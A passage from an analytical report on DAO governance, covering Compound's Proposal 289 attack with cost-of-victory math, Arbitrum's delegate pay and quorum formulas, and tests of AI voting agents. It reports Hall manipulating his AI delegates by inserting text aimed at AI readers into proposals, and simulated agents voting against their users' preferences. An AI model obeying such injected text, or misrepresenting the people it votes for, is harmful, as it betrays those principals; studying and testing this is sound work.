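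Voting on Proposal 289 ran from a Thursday night to a Sunday, and Lewellen suspected the group chose a weekend because fewer delegates would be watching. According to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, only 57 addresses voted.

Even so, turnout was high for Compound. The 1.3 million votes were 13% of the total supply, compared with an average of 7.7% up to 2022. If about 19% of all COMP was delegated, as it was in September 2025, roughly two thirds of the delegated tokens voted. The opponents fell 48,555 votes short, about 0.5% of the supply, and alextnetto.eth and colleagues note that most of the other large holders were exchanges and venture capital firms that had not delegated their tokens.

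Humpy denied trying to steal anything and pointed to the safeguards in the proposal. Under the text of Proposal 289, the multisig could invest or withdraw the tokens only after Compound's voters had switched on the matching "phase". Wintermute, a trading firm that votes at Compound, replied that voters could only authorize a withdrawal, not carry it out, so they would have to trust the multisig to return the tokens. Ogle, one of the multisig's five members, told followers on X that he had not known about the vote, though he doubted that the group meant any harm.

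The multisig would also have chosen who voted with the 499,000 COMP from the treasury, which could have helped the group win its next vote. Alextnetto.eth and colleagues estimated that the group's share of the supply would have risen from 6% to 11%.

### How the two sides settled

About an hour after the result, a delegate submitted Proposal 290. It would have given a community multisig control of the timelock, so that the multisig could cancel Proposal 289 and others like it.

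Voting on Proposal 290 would open about 44 hours (13,140 blocks) after submission, and everyone's voting power would be fixed at that point. The timelock would hold the 499,000 COMP for 48 hours, so the Golden Boys would get the treasury's tokens about three hours too late to use them in that vote. But the group still had the 682,191 votes that had just won, so the defenders would have needed to find new support within two days.

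Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that the Golden Boys gave up Proposal 289 in return for a product that would pay people to lock up COMP. Compound's DAO would control the product and its risk settings, according to Blocmates' *Compound governance attack whale agrees to revoke proposal*. Compound then canceled the proposal.

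Humpy reached a similar truce with Balancer in 2022, where he had controlled more than half of the votes through several wallets. Haig reports that Humpy collected $1.8 million in newly issued tokens from one trading pool in six weeks, while Balancer earned $18,000 in fees.

The deal protected Compound's treasury but did not address voter apathy. It gave idle holders a possible reason to lock up their tokens but no particular reason to vote, and the Golden Boys kept the tokens they had used to win the vote.

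### What it costs to win a vote

The Compound count makes it possible to estimate the price of a victory. An attacker needs enough votes to reach quorum and to beat the votes against. If $P$ is the token's price, $Q$ the quorum and $A$ the number of votes against, the tokens cost at least

$$P \times \max(Q,\ A + 1)$$

The 499,000 COMP were worth about $24 million, or $48 each. The table assumes that the attacker can buy any number of tokens at that price.

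| Who votes against | Votes needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400,000 | $19.2 million |
| As many as on the July 15 proposal | 578,661 | $27.8 million |
| As many as on Proposal 289 | 633,637 | $30.4 million |
| Every other holder | just over 5,000,000 | $240 million |

Han, Lee and Li's model assumes that all the small holders oppose the whale, as in the last row. At Compound, so many holders did not vote that winning took about an eighth as many votes.

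The attacker also keeps the tokens, so the cost is whatever value they lose. COMP fell 6.7% after the vote, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024). On $30.4 million of tokens, the loss is about $2 million.

Now suppose the attacker could take the 499,000 COMP outright, which Proposal 289 did not allow. If the price falls by a fraction $f$, the attacker breaks even when the loss on the purchased tokens equals the value of the stolen ones:

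$$633{,}637 \times f = 499{,}000 \times (1 - f)$$

This gives $f = 0.44$, so the theft would be profitable unless COMP lost more than 44% of its value. In practice the margin is smaller, because buying that many tokens drives the price up and selling them drives it down.

Raising the quorum would help only in the first row of the table. On Proposal 289, both sides passed 400,000 votes, so the number of votes needed to win depended on the opponents' turnout. A higher quorum also blocks ordinary proposals when few people vote, which was Arbitrum's problem.

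### Arbitrum pays its delegates

Arbitrum is a blockchain that makes Ethereum transactions cheaper. *From Engagement to Rewards*, the final report on the Arbitrum DAO's first payment program for delegates, counted an average of nearly 18 Snapshot proposals a month. In March 2024 the DAO began paying delegates to keep up with the proposals, through a program managed by the consultancy SEEDGov.

SEEDGov's *Delegate Incentive Program (DIP)* (2024) set out the rules for a second version, which started that November:

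- **Who could apply.** Delegates needed more than 50,000 ARB of voting power, which 176 of them had, and must have voted in at least 75% of on-chain votes in the previous 90 days.
- **How SEEDGov scored them.** Each delegate got a monthly score. Forum comments made up 30% of it, the largest part. Snapshot votes made up 20%, the on-chain voting record 15% and published explanations of votes 10%.
- **What they earned.** A score of at least 65% brought $3,000 a month, and the best delegates could earn $7,000, in ARB. With up to 50 delegates, the maximum cost was $4.2 million a year.

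The DAO set the pay in dollars because the first version had paid a fixed number of tokens. Under that version, a perfect score was worth about $8,500 in March 2024 and $2,750 five months later, because ARB had fallen from $1.70 to $0.55.

The payments were large compared with the value of the votes they kept active. At $0.55 per ARB, the minimum voting power of 50,000 ARB was worth $27,500, and a delegate with that minimum could earn more than that in four months at the top rate. The pay makes more sense as a salary for reading and improving proposals, and SEEDGov wanted delegates to become professionals.

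SEEDGov's mid-term report, also titled *From Engagement to Rewards* (2024), found that participating delegates' voting rates rose by 12% on Snapshot and 13% on-chain compared with the three months before the program. The comparison has no control group, so delegates who signed up may have been planning to vote more anyway. They also had to vote to get paid.

The program had less effect on everyone else. According to a reply on the *Constitutional Quorum Threshold Reduction* thread, delegates had about 353 million ARB of voting power in January 2024 and 364 million in May 2025, a rise of 3% over a period that included more than a year of payments. Fewer delegates were voting, and each had more votes on average. The payments went to people who were already delegates, so they gave holders of idle tokens little new reason to delegate.

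### Complaints about quality and fairness

Because comments counted toward pay, delegates wrote more of them. SEEDGov noticed that some had used AI to generate feedback from other people's comments, though it did not consider the problem widespread. A delegate later wrote in *Delegate Incentive Program Questions and Feedback* that the program's demands had caused "AI comments and SPAM" on the forum. SEEDGov had hoped to prevent this by grading the depth and influence of comments instead of counting them. That made pay depend on SEEDGov's judgment, which led to a different complaint.

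In September 2025, *A Call for a Fairer, More Effective, and Accountable Arbitrum DAO* (2025) asked voters to undo that year's changes to the rules. It objected that version 1.6, which took effect in February, had penalized small delegates and left payments to the managers' opinion. It gave these figures, from which the averages follow:

| Month | Version | Paid delegates | Total paid | Average per delegate |
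|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.5 | 49 | $262,228 | $5,352 |
| January 2025 | 1.51a | 32 | $205,534 | $6,423 |
| February 2025 | 1.6 | 21 | $90,244 | $4,297 |
| March 2025 | 1.6 | 25 | about $100,000 | about $4,000 |

The critics blamed version 1.6 for the drop in paid delegates, but 17 of the 28 who dropped off by February had left the paid list in January, before it took effect. SEEDGov replied on the *Delegate Incentive Program (DIP)* thread that fewer people had earned a reward because the DAO had less business to discuss, and that applicants had risen from 61 in October to 78 in May. Version 1.7, approved in August 2025, cut pay by about 40%.

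In December 2025 voters replaced the program with a simpler one. Frisson's *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* proposed paying delegates for each vote if they publish their reasons within five days. SEEDGov no longer grades comments. A delegate now needs 200,000 ARB of voting power, four times the earlier minimum, and must still vote on 75% of proposals. The rules exclude AI agents, which seems to rule out Event Horizon, whose AI delegates vote at Arbitrum. Frisson expected a typical month to cost about $32,000, roughly an eighth of the December 2024 total.

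Delegates earn nothing under this program if turnout falls short of the quorum target. Votes against count toward that target but not toward the official quorum, so delegates who oppose a proposal can be paid without helping it pass. The poll drew 124.5 million votes in favor, 34.2 million against and 73.7 million abstentions.

### Arbitrum lowers its quorum twice

Arbitrum's quorum was a percentage of votable tokens, meaning all ARB except unclaimed airdrops and its foundation's tokens. Ordinary proposals needed 3%, and constitutional proposals, which change the DAO's basic rules, needed 5%. The quorum rose as more tokens became votable, but the number of delegated tokens hardly changed. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional Quorum Threshold Reduction* (2025) warned that proposals with broad support could fail because turnout had fallen from 8% of votable tokens in early 2024 to 4% or 5% a year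 later.

The proposal was to lower the constitutional quorum from 5% to 4.5%, and it had to meet the 5% quorum to pass. It passed in July 2025 with 215.7 million votes in favor, 6.3 million against and 19 million abstentions. The quorum was 214.6 million votes. Abstentions count toward quorum, and without them the proposal would have cleared it by only about 1 million votes.

Several delegates saw the cut as a stopgap. One feared another vote in a year to lower the quorum from 4.5% to 4%, and another warned that repeated cuts would make an attack easier. By February 2026 the 4.5% quorum was 218.9 million votes, more than the 5% quorum had been in June 2025, because the number of votable tokens had kept growing.

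Voters then replaced the percentage with a formula based on delegated voting power (DVP), the total number of votes that delegates hold. As chvax.eth sets out in *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, it is

$$\text{quorum} = \min\{\text{maximum},\ \max\{\alpha \times \text{DVP},\ \text{baseline}\}\}$$

The quorum is a fixed share $\alpha$ of the delegated votes, subject to a lower and an upper limit. Delegates held 348.6 million votes when the proposal appeared.

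| Type of proposal | $\alpha$ | Baseline | Maximum | Quorum with 348.6 million delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | 0.5 | 150 million | 450 million | 174.3 million |
| Other | 0.4 | 100 million | 300 million | 139.4 million |

Arbitrum DAO's *DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026) received 247.9 million votes in favor and about 363,000 against, which together made up 71% of the delegated votes but only about 5% of all votable tokens. Arbitrum's delegates are unusually active. According to a post on the *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* thread, the next most active DAO reaches close to 30% of delegated tokens. Arbitrum's token holders are the inactive group, and have delegated only about 7% of the votable supply.

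The formula lowers the constitutional quorum by a fifth, but it doesn't always make an attack cheaper. Suppose nobody else votes, and an attacker buys $x$ million idle tokens and delegates them to themselves. The purchase raises the total delegated, so the attacker needs

$$x \geq 0.5 \times (348.6 + x)$$

which means 348.6 million tokens, compared with 218.9 million under the old rule. An attacker who buys tokens that already have a delegate doesn't raise the total and needs only 174.3 million. In either case, if the usual delegates turned out against the proposal, the attacker would have to beat roughly 250 million votes, and the quorum would hardly matter.

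ArbitrumDAO has worked around apathy by no longer counting idle tokens when it sets its quorum. In a post on *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, L2BEAT's governance team supported the formula as the only workable option, but wrote that it mainly eases symptoms.

### Jupiter stops voting for half a year

Two other DAOs suspended voting altogether in 2025, and low turnout was not the main reason in either case. Jupiter, a service on the Solana blockchain that searches exchanges for the best price, announced in June that votes would stop until 2026. Jupiter DAO's *Jup DAO FAQ [June 2025 Edition]* (2025) explains that the team wanted to redesign the DAO and found this hard while voting continued.

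Announcing the pause, Jupiter team member Kash Dhanda wrote of a "breakdown in trust" and a cycle of fear and doubt that grew with every vote, as DL News reported in *Solana exchange Jupiter pauses DAO voting amid 'breakdown in trust'*. Members had complained about the team's power. The team had received 20% of the 10 billion JUP tokens, and one team member had cast more than 4.5% of the votes on a recent proposal, more than anyone else, according to The Defiant's *Jupiter DAO Pauses Voting After Backlash Over Team's Voting Power* (2025). Two of the three founders said they did not vote with their tokens and never would.

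Jupiter had been sharing 50 million JUP every quarter among holders who locked up their tokens and voted. During the half-year pause in voting, it kept making these payments, based only on how many tokens people had locked and for how long.

Voting resumed in February 2026 with a disputed proposal from the team to postpone the next airdrop and stop other new token releases. The DAO had voted in 2024 to hold yearly airdrops for Jupiter's users. Jupiter's *Net-Zero Emissions* partly justified reopening the question by noting that fewer than 29% of the people currently locking tokens had voted on the airdrop in 2024. That figure doesn't measure apathy, since many of these people may have joined after the vote.

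Some users replied that they had paid fees for a year expecting the airdrop and could not vote because they had no locked tokens. Several objected that the proposal tied the airdrop to limits on the team's own tokens, so nobody could vote for one without the other.

The proposal passed with about 75% of more than 480 million votes, according to The Defiant's *Jupiter Cuts Token Emissions to Zero*. The votes cast equaled about 7% of the 7 billion JUP left after the team burned 3 billion. While voting was still open, SolanaFloor's *Over 81% of Whale Voting Weight Backs Zero Emissions* (2026) reported a widening split between large and small holders, so the earlier pause in voting had not settled the argument over who decides.

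### Scroll puts its foundation in charge

Scroll, another blockchain built on top of Ethereum, paused its DAO's votes in September 2025, when the DAO was less than a year old. The Block's *Scroll DAO to pause governance for redesign after leadership exits, says delegate* (2025) linked the pause to resignations. Scroll's *Weekly Governance Recap* confirmed that the leadership had paused new proposals and votes but that approved projects would continue. It also reported that all four proposals voted on that month had reached quorum.

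A week later Scroll said the reason was that DAO decisions took longer than the market allowed. Until the redesign was finished, the Scroll Foundation would support no new proposals except technical upgrades. Delegates doubted the explanation. One pointed out that the team already had to approve and post every proposal, so delegates could hardly have been slowing it down. Another, danielo, argued that the process was slow because delegates were making operational decisions, such as choosing a company to manage the treasury, that they should have left to a committee.

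Molina's *Governance Framework Update (Scroll DAO 2.0)* listed uneven participation and inactive delegates among the problems, so apathy was by then among the reasons for the change. The new rules gave delegates less power. The foundation would choose the first committee members and about 30 "verified" delegates, keep a veto, and be able to approve some critical changes without a vote. The proposal passed by 1,828,190 votes to 0, with a quorum of 1.6 million, and took effect on January 2, 2026.

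Scroll then lost its most important application. In *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount* (2026), yyctrader reported that deposits had fallen 96% from their 2024 peak by the spring of 2026. Scroll's *Governance Update* (2026) announced that four of the DAO's five paid roles would end by April 30. It also proposed dissolving the Security Council, the group that controlled upgrades, and giving its powers, including control of the voting contract, to a multisig run by Scroll. Delegates asked who would sign for the multisig and why the change wasn't going to a vote.

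## Tests of AI voters on past and constructed ballots

An AI agent that reads proposals and votes on them would remove most of the effort that keeps small holders from voting. Voting still wouldn't be profitable for them, since even a cent per proposal is far more than they can expect to gain. But someone who cares a little about a project might pay a cent for an agent to vote, even if they wouldn't spend half an hour doing it themselves.

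To test whether such an agent would vote well, researchers have mostly had models vote on proposals that people had already decided, or on proposals the researchers wrote for the test.

### Replaying 3,383 DAO votes

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had an agent vote on 3,383 past Snapshot proposals from Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. Just over half of the proposals came from Balancer and Aura, a service built on Balancer. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

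For each proposal, the software collected the text, the options and the votes cast so far. It also scored the forum comments as positive or negative, tracked which option had led at each stage of the vote, and looked up similar past proposals and how the token's price and the service's deposits had changed afterward. The model had instructions to pick the one option that would do most for the DAO's long-term growth, to assume that its choice could change the result, and to treat the running count as only one piece of evidence.

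The agent chose the winning option in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of AI agents on blockchains, calls this the most systematic test so far and concludes that language models can already approximate the median voter.

An agent that sees the running count could copy the leading option, so Capponi and colleagues repeated the test using only information available when each proposal opened. The agent changed its choice on 134 proposals (4%), and its agreement with the results fell only to 91.7%, so copying explains little of that agreement. The model's training data may still have included information about some of the older votes, which the researchers did not test.

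### A gap of 16 points or four

The agent's 92.5% is an average over proposals, while the human 76.6% is an average over people who had voted at least five times. Half of the proposals had 145 voters or fewer, but the mean was 1,143, so a few popular proposals weigh heavily in the human average.

Suppose nine proposals each have ten different voters, who all agree, and a tenth has 1,000 other voters, who split 60 to 40. On average, people sided with the winner 96% of the time if each proposal counts equally, but 63% of the time if each voter does. An agent that picked every winner would seem to beat people by 4 or 37 points, depending on which average is used.

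The paper also compares the agent with human voters for each type of proposal, so the results for both can be averaged across proposals. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Type of proposal | Proposals | Human voters who chose the winner | Agent chose the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, "change = yes" | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, "change = no" | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
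| Several options, "change = yes" | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, "change = no" | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| All proposals | 3,382 | 88.1% | 92.5% |

The gap shrinks from 16 points to about four. When votes are weighted by tokens, people did slightly better than the agent, since 94% of the voting power backed the winning option on average.

Elsewhere, Capponi and colleagues report an even smaller gap, with an average of 0.912 for the agent and 0.908 for human voters. But they also give both numbers as the agent's own scores, one weighted by tokens and the other counting each voter once, so the "human" figure is probably mislabeled.

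The agent did much worse on close votes. It picked the winner in 54% of the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power. For the 118 of these with two options, the figure was 58%, which is within the range that coin flips could produce. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters on close votes, but they don't report how often human voters picked the winner in them.

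On average in these close votes, 67% of voters agreed with the agent, but they held only 45% of the voting power. The agent's choices were therefore closer to those of ordinary voters than to those of large holders, at least when the two groups disagreed.

### How a simple rule would score

DAOs approve most of what they vote on, so a program that always voted for the proposed change would also pick many winners. The table labels 2,913 of 3,382 proposals "change." If that label means the change won, the program would be right 86% of the time, and the agent would be about six points better. But according to a note in the paper, the label describes what the proposal asks for. In that case the table doesn't show how many changes passed, and the program could score higher or lower than 86%.

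Other data suggest that simple rules are hard to beat. Voters approved 97.5% of the proposals that Cong and colleagues traced to proposal managers, so a program that always backed these managers would have scored higher on those proposals than the agent did on its own set. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* covers 127,281 Snapshot proposals and finds that the option the proposal's author voted for received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than an otherwise similar option. Options that approved the proposal had a 27.1-point advantage.

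The order is reversed in the largest finance DAOs, which most resemble the eight that Capponi and colleagues used. Approving options had an advantage of 45 to 52 points there, compared with 27 to 33 for the author's choice. Voting yes is probably the better simple rule for those DAOs.

A program could also copy the proposal author's vote in many cases, since authors voted first on 54% of proposals with at least ten voters. Capponi and colleagues tested neither rule, so it's unclear how much the agent's reading of forums, prices and past proposals added.

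### Did the agent choose well?

Picking the winning option shows good judgment only if winning options are usually the right ones, so Capponi and colleagues looked at market reactions. Weighted by the number of proposals of each type, the token's price rose after about 47% of the options the agent chose and 46% of those that won. Deposits rose after 51% and 50%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the agent's votes are economically valid instead of random, but all four figures are close to the 50% a coin toss would produce.

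The test was very unlikely to find a difference between the agent's record and the DAOs', because the agent chose the winning option in more than nine cases out of ten. When the agent chose a losing option, the market reacted to the option that won, so nobody can know how it would have reacted to the agent's choice.

*The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) has a better design, though it studies companies. It uses shareholder proposals that barely passed or barely failed. Chance largely decides the outcome of such close votes, so later differences in share prices are likely to be effects of the vote. When shareholders voted as the machine-learning model recommended, share prices rose about one percentage point more, relative to the market, than when they didn't. This is evidence that a model can recommend better votes than investors cast. This method would be hard to use for DAOs because so few of their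 votes are close.

Researchers can also write proposals whose quality they already know. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), simulated company boards judged sound and deliberately flawed proposals. Boards that trusted AI, distrusted it or were neutral gave the sound proposals similar scores. But when a flawed proposal would hand decisions to AI, the trusting boards rated it as much more workable and less risky than the skeptical boards did, and neutral boards were generally closer to the trusting ones. This matters for DAOs that vote on how much power to give AI delegates, such as those that Event Horizon runs at Arbitrum.

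### Matching a result and representing a person

An agent can predict results accurately and still represent a voter badly. Suppose Ana votes on 100 proposals with two options each and is on the losing side 30 times. An agent that picks the winner on 92 of the proposals will match her vote on between 62 and 78. Such an agent represents voters worse the more often they disagree with the majority, and those are the voters who most need a vote of their own.

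AI agents can match a group's total vote while misrepresenting many of its members. Suppose 60 of 100 people favor a proposal, and their 100 agents also split 60 to 40. If 20 supporters have agents that voted against it and 20 opponents have agents that voted for it, the total is correct, but only 60 agents voted the way their person wanted. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) therefore compares each emulated vote with the same person's reported vote, and separately compares group totals.

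Capponi and colleagues instructed their agent to serve the DAO's growth rather than represent anyone in particular. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) tests AI voters that represent individual people in simulated votes on U.S. policy. Some copied the views in a person's profile, and others, the "trustees", weighed the person's short-term and long-term interests. The trustees' votes were closer to expert opinion on well-understood issues. A holder who wants a good result might prefer a trustee, but a trustee may vote against what the holder asked for.

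### Andrew Hall's AI delegate

Hall, the political economist who studied delegation hubs, built an AI agent to represent himself and described it in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a post in his newsletter, Free Systems. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write a summary of his views on how companies should be run, which favored transparency and opposed concentrated power. He then gave the agent a shareholder proposal he considered hard, which asked Microsoft to report on the human rights risks of its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall himself would have given.

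This is only one vote, and Hall judged the match himself. His summary also included a dislike of proposals that replace evidence with ideology, so a no vote was fairly predictable.

Hall next built an agent to imitate ISS, a proxy adviser that recommends how investment funds should vote at shareholder meetings. ISS and its rival Glass Lewis control over 90% of the proxy advice market. Hall wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, gave the agent 35 real shareholder proposals, and got it to agree with ISS on more than 90% of them.

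That means the agent agreed on at least 32 of the 35 proposals. With so few proposals, an agent that scored 32 might have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Small changes to the instructions also shifted the rate noticeably, for example when Hall emphasized long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders. He doesn't mention testing the final wording on new proposals, so the rate could be lower there. Hall concludes that much of the ideology moves into the instructions, which somebody has to write.

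Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, ran a similar comparison and found 75% agreement. According to ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor*, they gave a language model ISS's published guidelines, the sponsor's arguments for each proposal and management's arguments against it, and asked it to vote for or against each one. They also checked that the model was applying the rules and not using knowledge of later events.

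Lee and Souther don't treat the other 25% as errors by the model. Its recommendations predicted shareholder support better than ISS's alone, and the model and ISS disagreed more often at companies that disclosed having a governance consultant. Lee and Souther suggest that such companies may have influenced ISS. An agent that agreed with ISS every time would have copied any such influence.

Hall also tested whether someone could manipulate his agents. When he added text aimed at AI readers to the Microsoft proposal, his personal agent changed its vote from no to yes. He says this took about ten minutes. The agent modeled on ISS was harder to sway, but he got it to reverse its vote on a proposal about diversity reporting at Disney. He recommends treating AI as one adviser among several, and wants tools that warn users when a small change in a proposal's wording changes the recommendation.

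People who write DAO proposals often have a financial interest in them, and many of these proposals move money. If an agent voted automatically, these writers would have a reason to tailor their proposals to it.

### Thirty students and their agents

Hall's class at Stanford provides a better test of whether an agent can learn someone's views, because the students voted first. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, reports that thirty undergraduates voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing what the survey was for. Later, in class, each student discussed their views with an agent running on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The software added the student's answers to the agent's instructions, and the agents then voted on the same ten proposals.

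On average, the agents matched their students 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Two agents matched on all ten. One of their students noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask about what it would find hardest to predict. The other asked his agent to argue with him.

Hall, Fleming and Mayhew put the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents were guessing. But the agents were better than guessing on average. If each had a 62% chance of matching on each vote, the probability that one agent would get all ten right is

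$$0.62^{10} \approx 0.0084$$

and the chance that at least two of thirty would do so is about 2.6%, or 1 in 38. It would be higher still if some students were simply easier to predict. The two students' methods may have helped, but the scores are weak evidence of it.

The class test also had no simple rule for comparison, such as predicting that every student would vote with the majority of the class. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares six language models, further trained for the task, with a rule that uses only a person's stated political orientation. The task is to predict which proposals from the programs of two Brazilian presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, people would choose. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants choosing Lula's policies, all six were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the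 rule.

### A legislature of agents

A week later, the students' agents met in a simulated legislature to vote on the three most divisive proposals from the survey. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make speeches or pay other agents to change their votes. Software enforced the deals, and students could watch but not intervene.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two, as the student would have wanted. Another voted against every one of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. A third changed sides on the issue that mattered most to its student. Many agents paid others that were already voting their way.

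Hall, Fleming and Mayhew caution that the tokens were worth nothing and that the legislature ran only once. In one of Hall's earlier simulations, agents that could amend their own constitution expanded it from under 200 words to almost 10,000 in twelve sessions and spent most of their debates on procedure.

The student whose agent changed sides suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) points to another possible cause, the distance between a voter's views and the model's default. Its models played members of the parliament and voted on real proposals. After reading invented debates, they changed their votes much more when playing politicians whose views were far from that default. The models also struggled to predict abstentions, which are common in DAOs. *Shareholder Democracy with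 AI Representatives* (2025) warns that this kind of unequal accuracy could leave some groups less well represented than others.

One remedy is to let people correct their agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* proposes that agents deliberate on people's behalf and then return to them for revision. This step would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save the holder.

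### Stand-ins for absent voters

Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, tested agents that vote only when their owners are absent. The voters were simulated, and the agents were simple statistical models instead of language models. In each of 50 rounds, 20 voters decided among five options. Every option had five features, such as cost or feasibility, and a voter approved an option if

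$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_5 x_5 + \varepsilon > \tau$$

Each $x$ is the option's score on a feature, each $w$ is how much the voter cares about that feature, $\varepsilon$ is a small random error, and $\tau$ is the voter's threshold for approval. The agent estimated the weights and the threshold from the voter's past approvals, then used them to fill in the missing votes.

The voters formed a majority of 14 and a minority of 6. Three of the four voting rules gave more influence to voters who had often lost earlier votes. Under two of these three, absences made voters wait longer for a result they approved of and made influence less equal. When AI agents stood in for absent voters, waiting times and the equality of influence stayed close to their levels under full participation until more than half of the voters were absent on average. Beyond that point, the agents had too few past votes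 to learn from.

Ordinary approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins, sometimes gave fairer results when some voters were absent. The minority could win when enough of the majority stayed away.

About 95% of DAO token holders don't vote, which is well beyond the range where the method worked. The holders who most need a stand-in have no voting record for it to learn from, so they would have to describe their views, as the Stanford students did. The simulation also made learning easy, because the agents used the same formula as the voters they imitated. It gave each voter one vote, whereas stand-ins for small token holders in a DAO would have very little voting power, however well they represented those holders.

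### Newer models and their leanings

The agents that Capponi and colleagues and the Stanford class tested ran on small models, which are weaker than the best models of late 2026. In *Invisible Coalition Partner*, Barmettler (2026) tested newer models on past Swiss referendums, in which citizens vote on specific proposals, much as DAO members do. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 97.9% of them. It probably didn't just remember the results, because across the models Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on referendums held after a model's release.

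But xAI's Grok matched only 60.4%. Grok and a Mistral model voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether progressive or conservative. In a DAO, a model that usually votes no would oppose most of what passes. The agent that Capponi and colleagues tested was right on 99% of the largest group of proposals, perhaps partly because its model leaned toward yes.

Models also have leanings when they recommend parties. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared Google's Gemini with a formula that matches German voters to the closest party on the issues they care about. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters, but Gemini was much more likely to recommend the AfD, a far-right party. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that in Japan's February 2026 election, five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist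 Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could read, so agents from different companies can make the same mistake. Such shared errors would do more damage if, as Hall fears, a few dominant AI systems came to handle most votes.

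## AI delegates in live DAOs and where their voting power goes

AI agents at Arbitrum have cast real votes with voting power the DAO supplied, whereas the votes in these tests had no effect. In September 2024, Arbitrum's voters lent 7,000,000 ARB of voting power from the treasury for one year to a pool run by Event Horizon, according to L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

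Anyone who passed an identity check could join the pool for free. Members voted among themselves on each Arbitrum proposal, and the pool then cast all its votes for the option with the most support. The MSS, a group of keyholders that managed accounts for the DAO, kept the tokens and could veto the pool's vote.

### Borrowed votes attract few people

Event Horizon expected small holders to take part if their votes counted for more. Someone with $500 of ARB had about 1,000 votes, while each voter in a pool of about 160 would direct roughly 43,000 votes.

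In the condition for voting, $p \times B > C$, borrowed votes raise $p$, the chance of deciding the result, but not $B$, the holder's gain from a good decision, because the holder still owns the same few tokens. With 43 times as many votes, the small holder in the earlier example would see the expected gain from voting rise from $0.00005 to about $0.002, and reading the proposal would still cost thousands of times as much.

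The pool's first six months fit this calculation. Event Horizon had estimated that a few thousand people would vote, but its mid-term report put the average at 10 to 15 per proposal. With ten voters, each person directed 700,000 ARB, and six of them could commit all 7 million.

Event Horizon published the voters' reasons on Arbitrum's forum. Eight people gave reasons on a request for a larger grants budget, and nine did on a plan to invest part of the treasury. At most two of those nine opposed the investment plan, yet the pool voted against it. Voters who gave no reason may have decided the result, but the post includes no explanation.

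Then someone voted in the pool through fake accounts. Event Horizon thought the culprit was probably another delegate who wanted to cause trouble, and admitted that its identity check had been too weak. About 30 accounts voted that day, so 16 were enough to direct the whole pool. Buying 7 million ARB would have cost about $3.5 million at the price Event Horizon was using, but the fake accounts needed no tokens.

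### From ten voters to 150 agents

By then, Event Horizon had spoken with several dozen users. They liked having more votes but not the work of reading forum threads, joining calls, voting twice on the same proposal and explaining each vote. The project concluded that it had raised the reward for voting but neglected the effort it required.

In early 2025 it therefore gave each user an AI agent. After the user answered a few questions, which took less than two minutes, the agent voted on every proposal. It read the proposal and the forum discussion and wrote a reason for each vote. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote and could overrule it in the chat. Within two weeks, the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150.

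This growth is a poor measure of how many people were paying attention, because an agent keeps voting until its user stops it. Someone who tried the service once and forgot about it counts as a voter on every later proposal.

The switch also gave Event Horizon more control over the pool. To stop fake accounts, it required all votes to go through the agents, blocked users who hid their location, and tracked users' IP addresses. It could read every conversation between users and their agents and freeze groups of agents that looked suspicious. Users who thought it had frozen their agents by mistake could appeal on the forum if they publicly identified their accounts. Event Horizon called the "greater centralization" justifiable because the pool was free and nobody was entitled to its votes.

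As another concession to delegates who feared the pool's size, the project would have had the pool abstain from contested votes it was likely to decide. Its 7 million votes would still have counted toward quorum. But abstaining in those cases would have kept the pool from exercising power in the sense that Fritsch and colleagues measured, because the small holders it was supposed to empower could only have added to majorities that didn't need them.

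### Ten people or a thousand agents

Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would be clearly better than 10 people voting for themselves. Whether that is right depends on the kind of mistakes the agents make.

Suppose the pool has 1,000 users, of whom 520 favor a proposal and 480 oppose it. The table shows the probability that the pool votes with the majority of its users, counting a tie as one half.

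| Who votes | Chance that the pool follows the majority |
|---|---|
| Ten users picked at random | 55% |
| 1,000 agents, 95% accurate, independent mistakes | 99.5% |
| 1,000 agents, 62% accurate, independent mistakes | 62% |
| 1,000 agents, 95% accurate, all mistakes against the proposal | 0% |

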